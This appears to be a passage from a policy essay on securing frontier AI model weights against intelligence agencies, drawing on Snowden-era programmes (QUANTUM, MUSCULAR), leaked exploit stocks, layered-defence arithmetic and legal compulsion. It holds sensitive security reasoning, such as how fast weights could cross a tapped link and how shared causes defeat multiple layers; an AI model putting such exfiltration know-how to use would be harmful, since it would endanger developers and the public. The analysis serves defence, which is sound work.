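QUANTUM was a family of NSA programmes that used the agency's positions on the internet's backbone, the main routes that carry its traffic. Some of them put implants on targets' computers while they browsed the web. One version, which involved Facebook, went into operation in October 2010 after the NSA tested it on about a dozen targets. The Intercept also cites a 2010 document that lists at least five variants in operation at Menwith Hill, an NSA base in northern England. GCHQ helped build three of them into a system of its own.

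Two of the programmes were for disruption. The NSA developed one in 2004 that stopped targets from reaching certain websites, and in 2008 it first tested another that corrupted the files they downloaded. AI developers download enormous amounts of code and training data, and an agency with access to the internet backbone might interfere with some of it in a similar way.

As late as April 2013, GCHQ was reluctant to take part in QUANTUM because of "legal/policy restrictions". This is one of the few limits on these programmes that appear in the agencies' internal documents, and a company can hardly rely on it for protection.

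Facebook said it had no evidence of the reported activity and had in 2013 switched its users to HTTPS, which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. The switch made such attacks harder. EFF advised every website to encrypt by default, and most of the web now does, so the programmes in the documents would reach much less of today's traffic. But the NSA and its partners had strong reason to keep their access to the internet backbone. "Hacking routers has been good business for us and our 5-eyes partners," one NSA analyst wrote in December 2012, adding that other countries were getting better at it too.

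The SL5 Network has no connection to the internet, so nobody can browse from it and QUANTUM would have no direct way in. But the engineers who use it presumably also have ordinary laptops for email and the web. An implant on one of those laptops wouldn't give an agency access to the weights, but the agency could use it to learn who works on them, when those people travel and which suppliers they use.

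### The tap on Google's and Yahoo's internal links

On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had secretly broken into the main links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. The agency could "collect at will" from hundreds of millions of accounts, according to The Tico Times' reprint of the story, *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). The Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) reports that the NSA ran the project, code-named MUSCULAR, with GCHQ.

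Butler Eagle's *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers* reports that, according to an internal NSA account dated 9 January 2013, the project had sent back more than 180 million new records in the previous 30 days, or about six million a day. Some records showed only who had sent or received an email and when, while others contained text, audio or video.

Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, said the agency had no access to the companies' servers, but the report was about the links between those servers. Yahoo said it had strict controls and had given no agency access to its data centres. That may well have been true, since the agencies didn't need Yahoo's permission to intercept the links.

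Almost two months before the tap became public, The Japan Times' *Google races to keep out government spies* (2013) reported that Google had approved a plan in 2012 to encrypt traffic between its data centres and had sped it up in June 2013. Reason's *Google Encrypts Data Streams in Slap at NSA* quotes Eric Grosse, Google's head of security engineering, as saying "It's an arms race." Grosse later contributed to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. By 20 March 2014 Google was encrypting data as it moved between its servers, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Google Says It's Beefed Up Encryption Because Of NSA Revelations* (2014). Yahoo finished encrypting its links at about the same time.

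Of all the leaked operations, MUSCULAR comes closest to what a thief of model weights would want. None of the public air-gap cases involved moving a very large file. In MUSCULAR, the companies moved the data themselves in the ordinary course of business, and the agencies only had to copy it in transit. A developer that sends its weights between data centres creates the same opportunity. An unencrypted one-terabyte model would pass a tap on a 100-gigabit-per-second link in 80 seconds, while an intruder inside the building would need 20 months to take it out under RAND's limit of 50 gigabytes a month.

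### What the thefts revealed about exploit stocks

An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a software flaw. A zero-day is most useful when nobody else knows of it. RAND cites its own 2017 study, which found that half of the zero-days it examined remained unknown to outsiders for at least five years. Since 2014, Google's researchers have counted an average of 30 zero-days a year that attackers were already using, excluding those that nobody caught.

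The Shadow Brokers' first release, in August 2016, contained tools for attacking firewalls made by Cisco, Fortinet and others. Cisco confirmed that one tool used a flaw it had not known about. The files dated from 2013, so the NSA had apparently kept a way into some of Cisco's firewalls for at least three years. Firewalls guard the edge of a network, which makes them a very good place for an intruder to start.

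In April 2017 the group published a set of exploits for Microsoft Windows, including EternalBlue. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft. Microsoft issued a fix in March, a month before the release. In May the WannaCry attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used EternalBlue to infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In June the NotPetya attack, which the US government blamed on Russia, also used EternalBlue and caused damage that some estimates put above $10 billion. Microsoft even fixed versions of Windows it no longer supported, and its president, Brad Smith, criticised governments for stockpiling flaws instead of reporting them.

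RAND reports that Chinese state hackers obtained another NSA exploit, EpMe, before the Shadow Brokers leak and used it for at least four years before anyone discovered the flaw. An agency's stock of exploits is therefore also a danger to its own country's companies.

Vault 7 showed that the CIA had a similar stock. WikiLeaks counted 24 exploits for Android phones alone, some of which the CIA had obtained from the NSA, GCHQ or contractors. Apple and Google said they had already fixed many of the flaws in the files. But Cisco studied the documents and found a serious flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches.

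The US government has a formal procedure for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret. China requires people to report flaws to the state, so RAND expects the Chinese government to see most of those found in China before they are fixed. Neither country needs to rely on the open market, where a single zero-day costs between $10,000 and $2.5 million. At the top price, an OC4 operation could buy four with its whole budget, and an OC5 operation could buy 400.

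### Why each further target costs so little

A company might reason that if an attack on its browser costs $500,000 to develop, only an attacker with $500,000 to spend on it is a threat. RAND warns against this kind of estimate, because states reuse what they build. If F is the cost of building a capability, m the extra cost of each use and n the number of targets, then:

average cost per target = F ÷ n + m

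Suppose a capability costs $10 million to build and another $50,000 for each target an agency uses it against. Using it against one target would cost $10.05 million, but using it against 200 would cost an average of $100,000 per target.

Each use also risks losing the exploit, since the victim might notice and the maker might then fix the flaw for everybody. This risk protects unimportant targets quite well, because an agency won't risk its best exploits on them, but it protects the owner of a frontier model much less.

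A large stock also changes which defences make sense. RAND argues that monitoring software and a modest number of layers may stop an attacker who has two zero-days but not one who has 50. As a simple illustration, if a company picks two different products at random from 100 and relies on one for each of two layers, an attacker with flaws in two of the 100 has both layers covered in about 0.02 per cent of cases. An attacker with flaws in 50 has both covered in about 25 per cent. The better-supplied attacker can also switch to another flaw if a software update fixes one.

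### What the head of the NSA's hacking unit found difficult

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of TAO, gave a talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference on how to keep out hackers like those he led. Joyce, who later contributed to the SL5 Standard, said that state hackers use zero-days less often than people think, because they can usually get into a large corporate network at less risk by being patient and using known weaknesses. His teams often succeeded because they had learned a network better than the people who ran it.

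The defences he called a hindrance were fairly ordinary. They included giving very few people administrator rights, dividing a network into separate parts, installing updates quickly and allowing only approved programs to run. He also disliked meeting a separate system that recorded all of a network's traffic, provided that somebody read the logs.

Joyce had reasons to play down zero-days, and he was unlikely to tell an audience which defences his unit couldn't beat. But his account fits the case of EternalBlue, which did its worst damage at least two months after Microsoft released the fix. Nearly everything on his list also appears in RAND's first four levels.

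His talk shows that these measures make the NSA's work slower and riskier, but not that they would keep it out. Once the easy routes are closed, a determined agency has to use its zero-days. A stock of unknown flaws therefore matters most against companies that have already followed his advice.

### Two, four and eight layers

The arithmetic behind RAND's independent layers looks very good. If each layer failed in half of all attempts, a deliberately pessimistic figure chosen for illustration, the chance of eight layers all failing together would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent.

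Now add a 10 per cent chance that some single cause defeats every layer at once. If c is the chance of the shared cause, the total becomes:

P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

| Level | Layers | All layers fail if they are independent | All layers fail with a 10 per cent chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 2 | 25% | 32.5% |
| SL4 | 4 | 6.25% | 15.6% |
| SL5 | 8 | 0.4% | 10.4% |

If the layers might share a cause of failure, doubling them from four to eight reduces the risk by only a third, instead of sixteenfold. Adding more layers would never bring the risk below 10 per cent. To reduce it to 1 per cent with eight layers, the company would have to cut the chance of a shared cause to about 0.6 per cent. At SL5, it should therefore probably spend more effort looking for shared causes than adding layers.

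Security layers can fail from a shared cause, which is easy to overlook. Several layers may run on the same operating system, accept the same administrator's login or depend on the same team to approve changes. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers, somebody in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. SL5 bans key recovery, which removes one such shortcut. RAND also requires testers to attack each layer separately. They would find a weak layer this way, but could miss a cause of failure that affects all the layers unless they also look for one.

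Every route to the weights must also pass through all eight layers. RAND points out that a forgotten copy on a less secure machine can undo otherwise thorough protection, and that strong software security doesn't make up for weak physical security.

The defender's risk also grows with time. Suppose each layer has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any month, but the attacker can keep trying for three years and never loses a layer once through it. Each layer then has an 84 per cent chance of failing at some point, and all eight fail in about 25 per cent of cases. This result depends mostly on the assumption that the attacker keeps every gain. A company that regularly rebuilds its systems from trusted copies and reads its logs forces the attacker to start again.

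*SL5 Standard for AI Security* doesn't call for eight layers, but several of its controls look reasonably independent. The output cap should still work after an intruder has taken over every server behind it, and the required accelerators should protect the weights from the servers the accelerators are installed in. Others could fail together. A stolen manufacturer's key could defeat both the firmware check and attestation, and two recruited custodians could get around both the two-person rule and the restrictions on entering the building. A careful count might give four or five layers against the theft of a whole model, and fewer against sabotage.

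So the layers hold as long as no single flaw, key, person or supplier can defeat all of them. SL3 has only two layers, and both may be software, so their protection depends on the attacker being weaker than an agency with a stock of unknown flaws like the NSA's.

### Two encryptors on a long line

MUSCULAR collected readable data because Google and Yahoo hadn't encrypted their internal links. The SL5 Standard requires two encryptors at each end of a link between sites, and either one should be enough to make this kind of tap useless.

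The idea of pairing devices from different manufacturers comes from the NSA, which calls it the "Rule of Two" and applies it when US agencies use commercial products to protect classified information. This is mildly reassuring even for a company that distrusts the NSA, because a bad rule would expose the US government's own secrets. But the rule could still have a weakness that the agency believes nobody else can find.

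The Shadow Brokers' files show why one encryptor isn't enough. They contained tools for attacking firewalls, which sit at the edge of a network, as encryptors do. An agency that could take over an encryptor wouldn't have to break the encryption, because it could read the data before the device encrypted it. If the data passed through another encryptor first, the agency would find only encrypted data and would need a way through both devices.

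The Standard also calls for physical protection of any line that carries a weight enclave's traffic out of a Red Zone, even when the traffic is encrypted. A company can practically install hardened pipes and alarms between two buildings on the same site, but it can't guard a cable across a continent or an ocean that way. Security over long distances therefore depends almost entirely on the encryption and the devices at each end.

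This helps explain why the paper lists long-distance links among its unresolved problems. An agency can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it. Old weights lose value as better models appear, which limits the harm, but a research idea or a list of staff with access may stay useful for longer. AI has also begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, as its attack on the HAWK signature scheme showed, so it would be unwise to assume today's methods will last for decades.

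Two encryptors would have stopped MUSCULAR as the documents describe it. Against a Five Eyes agency today, they protect the link only if the two products don't share a component, an administrator or a weak standard. The Standard's decision to send full copies of the weights on physical media is therefore sensible, although it moves much of the risk to the people who carry the disks.

### AI that finds flaws

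For most of the period the leaks cover, finding a zero-day in a major product took a skilled person weeks or months. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Mozilla, its developer, rated 14 of them high severity. In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

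AI that finds software flaws makes large stocks of zero-days available to more attackers. Gekker and colleagues warn that AI helps malicious actors find vulnerabilities and attack on a larger scale. In its tiers, RAND assumes that criminals have a few zero-days and leading states have many. If a criminal group can now collect dozens, two layers may no longer be enough even against the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. A model that finds flaws well is also a more attractive target, since a thief would get a steady supply of exploits along with the weights.

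Defenders can use the same models to find the flaws first. A rough formula shows how much this could matter:

size of stock = new flaws found per year × average years before someone else finds them

An agency that finds ten unknown flaws a year and keeps each for an average of five years has a stock of 50. If software makers use AI to find and fix the same flaws within six months, the stock falls to five. The agency would have to find 100 a year to get back to 50, which AI might also make possible. The outcome depends on who searches harder, and the makers have the advantage of searching their code before they release it.

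AI can also help to prove that code is correct, which removes whole classes of flaws at once. Engineers once needed about 20 person-years to do this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. AI models now write such proofs much faster, so proofs for the software on a company's most exposed devices are far more realistic than they were when RAND set out its levels. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on AI that writes secure code fifth in importance. Their reason was that AI also produces a lot of insecure code, which gives attackers more flaws to find.

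Fixing a flaw helps only after people install the fix. This is a particular problem for isolated networks, whose operators must screen and test every update first, so an isolated system may run with known flaws for weeks longer than a connected one. An intruder already inside could use those flaws without needing a zero-day.

### Connected and isolated systems

A system that stays connected to the internet and relies on software for protection is designed against attackers weaker than the Five Eyes agencies. That describes SL3 and, by most accounts, what the leading developers have now. The agencies could reach such a system with little effort using infrastructure they already run, and a large stock of unknown flaws could defeat a few software layers. AI may shrink that stock, but nobody has published evidence that it has already done so for the NSA or its partners.

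SL4 also allows connections, but it offers better protection because hardware enforces its output cap. A connected SL4 system protects against theft of a whole model if the company bases the cap on the size of the smallest useful copy and no software flaw can change the cap. It would do much less to protect a few lines of secret research or to prevent sabotage.

An isolated SL5 system on a single site can plausibly withstand mass exploitation over the internet, because TURBINE had to communicate with its implants and QUANTUM worked only against targets that used the internet. If the system spans two sites joined by a long-distance link, its defence also depends on the encryptors. An agency could still attack an isolated site through the site's suppliers, technicians or incoming data, but it would have to plan the operation for that particular building, and its earlier work on exploiting the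 internet would help much less.

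## When the attacker is the home government or an ally

Having to plan an operation for one isolated building is a serious obstacle for a foreign intelligence service. But most leading developers are American, and the NSA and the CIA are part of the developers' own government. So even if SL5 could stop an attacker as skilled as the Five Eyes, it might not stop the Five Eyes themselves.

The OC5 tier is clearly set high enough for attackers as skilled as the Five Eyes. But RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign nation working in secret, and it warns that developers will find security significantly harder if their own country's intelligence services have a history of using state power at home.

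RAND doesn't say which countries it means, but its examples suggest that the United States is at least partly included. In one, the FBI used a tool called Carnivore to monitor internet traffic under court orders around 2000. In another, US border officers pressed an employee of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to let them search his work phone. Both are closer to law enforcement than to espionage, but they show the state using powers that a foreign spy doesn't have.

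Those powers would change RAND's feasibility scores, because each score includes how willing an attacker is to accept the costs and risks. A military takeover scores only 2 for OC5 because RAND thinks it would be easy for a capable state, but enormously costly and likely to provoke retaliation. RAND's main example is the 2021 coup in Myanmar, when the country's own army sent armed soldiers into data centres and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. An army acting at home has much less reason to fear foreign retaliation.

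RAND already gives the maximum score for OC5 to access that a company's own leaders approve. It is mostly concerned with covert payments, but its example is Carnivore, where a court approved the access.

### Where SL5 relies on US agencies

Both frameworks include help from the US government at several points. Some of that help is optional, and a company could replace part of it.

| What the agencies supply | Where it appears | What a company could do without them |
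|---|---|---|
| Construction rules for secure rooms | RAND; SL5 Standard | Follow the published rules and inspect its own building |
| Emission and shielding specifications | SL5 Standard | Measure the shielding, but only against known kinds of emission |
| Advice on tamper-proof enclosures | RAND | Pay independent laboratories to attack the enclosure |
| Lists of trusted suppliers | RAND | Examine the equipment itself |
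| NSA-certified encryptors and approved chip factories | SL5 Standard, as options | Use commercial encryptors and factories |
| Counterintelligence support | RAND | Hire former officers, who no longer see current secrets |
| Help with vetting staff | SL5 Standard, as a possibility | Rely on private background checks |

The published rules carry the least risk, since the US government also relies on them to protect its own secrets. Private advice from an agency is harder to judge, because a company can't compare it with what the agency tells everyone else.

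Government help with personnel exposes a company most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires staff in the top three of its five vetting tiers to report foreign contacts, and staff in the top two to give notice of travel. If a company shared these records with the government in exchange for better vetting, an agency would learn who holds the keys to the weights and what might be used to pressure them.

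Other attackers could also get the records. In his 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research described how Chinese hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office. These included security clearance forms, which cover debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

RAND also wants staff at SL4 to know where to report suspicious access to the weights, and suggests the FBI if a senior executive is involved. That is good advice if a foreign intelligence service has bribed the executive, but it doesn't help if the executive is cooperating with the US government.

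Rob Joyce, the former NSA cybersecurity director, contributed to the SL5 Standard, but nothing suggests that he or anyone else steered the draft in an agency's favour. It would have been odd not to consult people who know how such attacks work. The reliance on agencies is more simply explained by governments' decades of experience protecting secrets from other governments, which few private organisations can match.

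### GCHQ's attack on an allied company

Governments also hack companies in friendly countries. In 2013, staff at Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecoms company, noticed that some email accounts had stopped receiving messages. They then found unusually sophisticated malware in the company's internal systems, according to The Intercept (2018). In an operation it called Socialist, Britain's GCHQ had broken into employees' computers, moved on to the most sensitive parts of the network and tapped the communications passing through it.

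Belgium and the United Kingdom were NATO allies and, at the time, both members of the European Union. Belgacom was majority state-owned, and Statewatch lists the European Parliament and the European Commission among Belgacom's major customers.

Der Spiegel identified GCHQ as the attacker in September 2013, using Snowden's documents. Belgian prosecutors spent years investigating, and in 2018 their confidential report leaked to the newspaper De Standaard. According to the South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*, the report concluded that British spies had probably acted on the instructions of UK ministers and had shut the operation down within minutes of its exposure. The same article reports that investigators traced spy software to three internet addresses registered in the UK by front companies, and that GCHQ declined to help when they asked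 who was behind the addresses.

The evidence that Britain was responsible is strong, because the attacker's own documents and the victim's investigation agree. The motive is less certain. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* suggests that GCHQ wanted to intercept calls between terrorist suspects, and perhaps governments linked to them. Intel Today's *State-Owned Telecom Giant Hacked by British Intelligence on Behalf of the US* (2018) reports that the investigators thought the British were working for the United States. Both accounts depend on a leaked report that the public hasn't seen in full.

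The prosecutors called the operation "exceptional between EU states" and warned that it could cause a diplomatic incident. In 2013 Belgium's prime minister, Elio Di Rupo, had promised "appropriate steps" if investigators confirmed that a foreign country was involved. Five years later, the prosecutors reportedly advised dropping the case because they lacked admissible evidence against particular people.

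For GCHQ, the consequence of being caught was therefore mostly embarrassment. We can't tell from one case how often allies hack one another, and alliances may well have prevented operations that nobody will hear about. But GCHQ hacked Belgacom only to get at other people's calls. An allied company with a frontier model would be a target in its own right, so an agency might accept worse consequences if it were caught.

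SL5's isolated network would have blocked the direct route from an employee's ordinary computer to the weights. Its supplier rules would have been less useful, because a list that sorts companies by whether their country is friendly would probably have marked British companies as trusted.

### How the law can replace hacking

A government with authority over a company may not need to break in. American and British law both give the government ways to demand a company's help, although legislators didn't write any of them with model weights in mind. No intelligence agency is publicly known to have used them to get a copy of a model.

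In the United States, the All Writs Act of 1789 lets judges order a company to help carry out other lawful orders, such as search warrants. In February 2016 a federal magistrate used it to order Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by writing special software, which the phone would have accepted only if Apple had signed it. Apple refused, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in, so no higher court decided how far such orders can go. Like the iPhone, the accelerators that the SL5 Standard describes would accept any firmware their maker signs, including firmware signed under a court order.

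Two other laws matter more to foreign developers. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US communications and cloud providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government compel providers to help it collect intelligence from foreigners outside the US, without a warrant for each target. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to more types of companies, and the new wording can cover data centres. The power lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. Lawyers could dispute whether a file of weights is the kind of data that either law covers.

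A government can apply pressure without going to court. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the US Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest. The department wanted the company to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about terms of use rather than a copy of the weights, but a government with its own copy wouldn't have needed the company to change its terms.

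American courts can also protect a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authorisation from Congress. A developer could bring a similar case if it was allowed to know what the government was doing and had time to act.

British law is more explicit. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to provide data, including by removing encryption it has applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and the company generally may not reveal that the notice exists. The Act defines operators broadly enough that some AI services might qualify. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British customers after press reports that it had received such a notice. The Intelligence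 Services Act 1994 allows a minister to authorise acts abroad that would otherwise be unlawful.

SL5's controls offer little resistance to a valid legal order. The two-person rule depends on at least one person refusing an improper request, but a valid order makes the request proper. The custodians of the weights could then approve a full copy on encrypted disks under the SL5 Standard's exception for large transfers, and the output cap, shielding and guards would not stop it, even when working as intended.

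RAND's proposed sealed device would protect the weights better, because it has no function for releasing them and the company therefore couldn't hand them over. But officials could take the device and use the model inside it, or order the company to build a version that does release the weights. If the chips erased their secrets in response to tampering during a lawful search, executives who had allowed this could be prosecuted for destroying evidence.

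### A US developer facing US agencies

SL5 assumes an adversary with less legal power over an American developer than the US government has, but no less skill. Better chips or thicker shielding wouldn't protect against that power, because the government could direct its demands to the people who control the hardware.

US agencies have good reasons not to steal American weights. They can usually buy access to the models, and developers already let government experts test new ones. An agency's stolen copy could also leak, as NSA and CIA hacking tools did, which would harm the country the agency is supposed to protect.

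An agency might still want a secret copy so that it could use the model without the developer's monitoring and for purposes the developer forbids. It could also study the copy for weaknesses before turning to a foreign rival's model. These motives are plausible, but no public evidence shows that any US agency has acted on them.

An American developer could reasonably defend itself mainly against foreign intelligence services and rely on courts, Congress and the press to protect it from its own government, as most companies do. But it should say that its security level depends on those institutions, because customers abroad may trust them less.

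### A developer or data centre in an allied country

A developer in London, Paris or Toronto has to consider the American government as well as its own. It probably trains on US-designed chips and may rent computers from a US cloud provider. A US agency could therefore have legal power over the developer's suppliers even if it has none over the developer.

A 2022 US executive order forbade intelligence agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allowed such collection to protect the national security of the United States or its allies. The US government increasingly treats advanced AI as a security matter, so a frontier model could easily fit that exception.

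The UK's rules are similarly broad. GCHQ may act for national security, and for the country's economic well-being in relation to people overseas where this overlaps with national security.

Allied developers also get less of the help SL5 relies on. US agencies have little reason to vet a French company's engineers or give it their list of compromised suppliers. The SL5 Standard leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices. A national agency such as GCHQ, whose National Cyber Security Centre advises British companies, could fill part of the gap. But it would face a difficult choice if it learned that the NSA was interested in a company it was advising.

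A US developer that builds a data centre abroad has a different problem, because the host government controls the police, the power supply and the land. Encrypted links and protected chips would make a seizure less useful, but the host would have plenty of time to examine whatever it took. The safest course is for the developer to put only its weaker models in countries whose governments it doesn't trust.

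SL5 can protect a developer in an allied country from a Five Eyes agency only if the developer's chips, cloud services and advisers are beyond that agency's legal reach and influence. Few developers outside the United States could meet that condition today.

### Outside the alliance

A Chinese developer is in almost the opposite position from an American one. The Five Eyes agencies would be foreign services working in secret, which is the situation RAND had in mind. They couldn't send the company a court order, and its own government would have good reason to help keep them out.

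The published parts of SL5 would be as useful to a developer in Shenzhen as to one in San Francisco. An output cap, a shielded room and a two-person rule work the same way in either country. The SL5 Standard cites a security design for Huawei's chips as one of the most promising available. The Shenzhen developer would need the Chinese government's supplier lists and vetting, and it would be wise to avoid equipment that passes through American hands, given the NSA's record of intercepting shipments.

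A developer in China would be at least as exposed to the Chinese state as an American developer is to the US government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support intelligence work, and Chinese courts offer far less protection against the government. RAND's warning about home intelligence services applies fully there.

A developer in a neutral country with a small intelligence service may be in the weakest position. It would buy foreign chips and couldn't expect much expert help from its own government. Neutrality also doesn't guarantee independence, since Swiss intelligence had known for decades that foreign intelligence services owned Crypto AG.

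### The argument for government help

Nevo makes the fullest case for involving the US government, arguing that companies have too little reason to pay for SL5. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, it wouldn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime. A developer that spent heavily on security would also fall behind competitors that didn't. Ladish makes a similar argument and guesses that SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

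Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't reproduce these methods. Ladish says governments have the best attackers, though probably not the best defenders, and can do things that would be illegal for a private tester. He thinks that without government testers, a company can hardly know whether it has reached SL5.

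The tests would be valuable, but they might be easier than a real OC5 operation because the agency could hold back its most valuable tools. If it used its best zero-day, the company would learn of the flaw and want to fix it. Each test would also teach the agency more about the company's weak points. Nevo's proposal would require quick repairs to serious flaws, but only to those the testers report.

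He also proposes full-scale SL5 data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories. This could bring armed protection and expertise no company could match, but it would also put the weights in a building the home government owns.

The public record supports the view that foreign theft is the more urgent threat. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter, starting with the less secure of the many companies involved. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the fighter's intellectual property alone. The record contains no comparable case of a US agency stealing an American technology company's technology, although the tap on Google's and Yahoo's links shows that the NSA would secretly collect American companies'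 data.

### The fear of dependence and seizure

Ladish supports heavy government involvement but is "quite worried" about a government exclusively controlling such a powerful technology. He points to documented cases of extreme abuse by governments, and says that any partnership needs ways to hold the state accountable. He also objects on practical grounds to leaving security to the government alone, since hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI. The best defensive engineers mostly work for technology companies, he adds, and government pay and bureaucracy make them hard to recruit.

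*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to take power. One of the main risks it describes is that a few people, including political leaders, could gain exclusive access to the most capable systems. Strong security can contribute to that danger, because if nobody outside a government project can reach or inspect a model, it is harder to find out what its controllers are doing with it.

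The two sides are not far apart, since Ladish wants government help and Nevo doesn't ask agencies to take over the companies. They differ mainly over which failure would be worse. Someone who expects a foreign theft within a few years will accept a good deal of dependence on the government to prevent it. But a company that relies on an agency for its vetting, suppliers and buildings can't easily refuse that agency later, so anyone who thinks a future government might misuse its control will want limits in place before the help arrives.

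Advice, test attacks and warnings about foreign spies from the government leave the company in control and can stop at any time, but government ownership of the buildings is much harder to reverse. A developer that faces serious foreign threats now would be sensible to accept that help and to demand strong legal safeguards before agreeing to government ownership.

### Agencies that also defend

One reply to these fears is that the NSA and GCHQ have a duty to protect their countries' computers as well as break into other people's. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checked digital signatures, instead of keeping it for its own use. The agencies also have a strong interest in keeping American and British weights away from China and Russia.

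The two missions conflict when an agency finds a weakness that it thinks only it can exploit, because it may then believe it can keep the weakness secret without endangering anyone at home. That judgement can turn out badly, as it did with EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that leaked in 2017 and was used in the WannaCry ransomware attack.

In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016, and set up a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019. Combining the two has advantages, because people who break into systems know what a defender should fix. But if an AI developer asks the directorate for advice, only the NSA's own rules prevent the agency's hackers from learning what the developer reveals.

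So the defensive mission makes agencies' help worth having against foreign services. It doesn't turn them into a safeguard against themselves.

### What outside checks could add

Independent inspectors could reduce a company's dependence on one government. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked methods for auditing AI companies as the seventh most important priority. But commercial auditors have their own interests. Three of that paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and could profit from the recommendations, as the paper acknowledges.

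Inspectors from several countries would be particularly useful against a planted weakness, though neither framework calls for them. If each inspection team had a 50 per cent chance of finding and reporting the weakness, the chance that at least one of three independent teams would do so is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 per cent. Teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia might not be independent if an agency from one of those countries had planted the weakness and asked the others to keep quiet. Teams from Switzerland, Brazil and Japan would probably be a better choice.

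Every team would also learn details of how the defences work. If each had a 10 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A company could limit the damage by showing foreign inspectors only the parts that stay secure when the design is public, such as the hardware that enforces the output cap. It would withhold the guards' schedules and the custodians' names.

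A company could also divide the key to its stored weights among people in different countries, so that no single government could force enough of them to cooperate. The keyholders would have to be independent of the company, since a court could otherwise order the company to have its staff cooperate. This would protect backups reasonably well but not a model in use, because the chips running it must decrypt the weights and are always in some government's territory.
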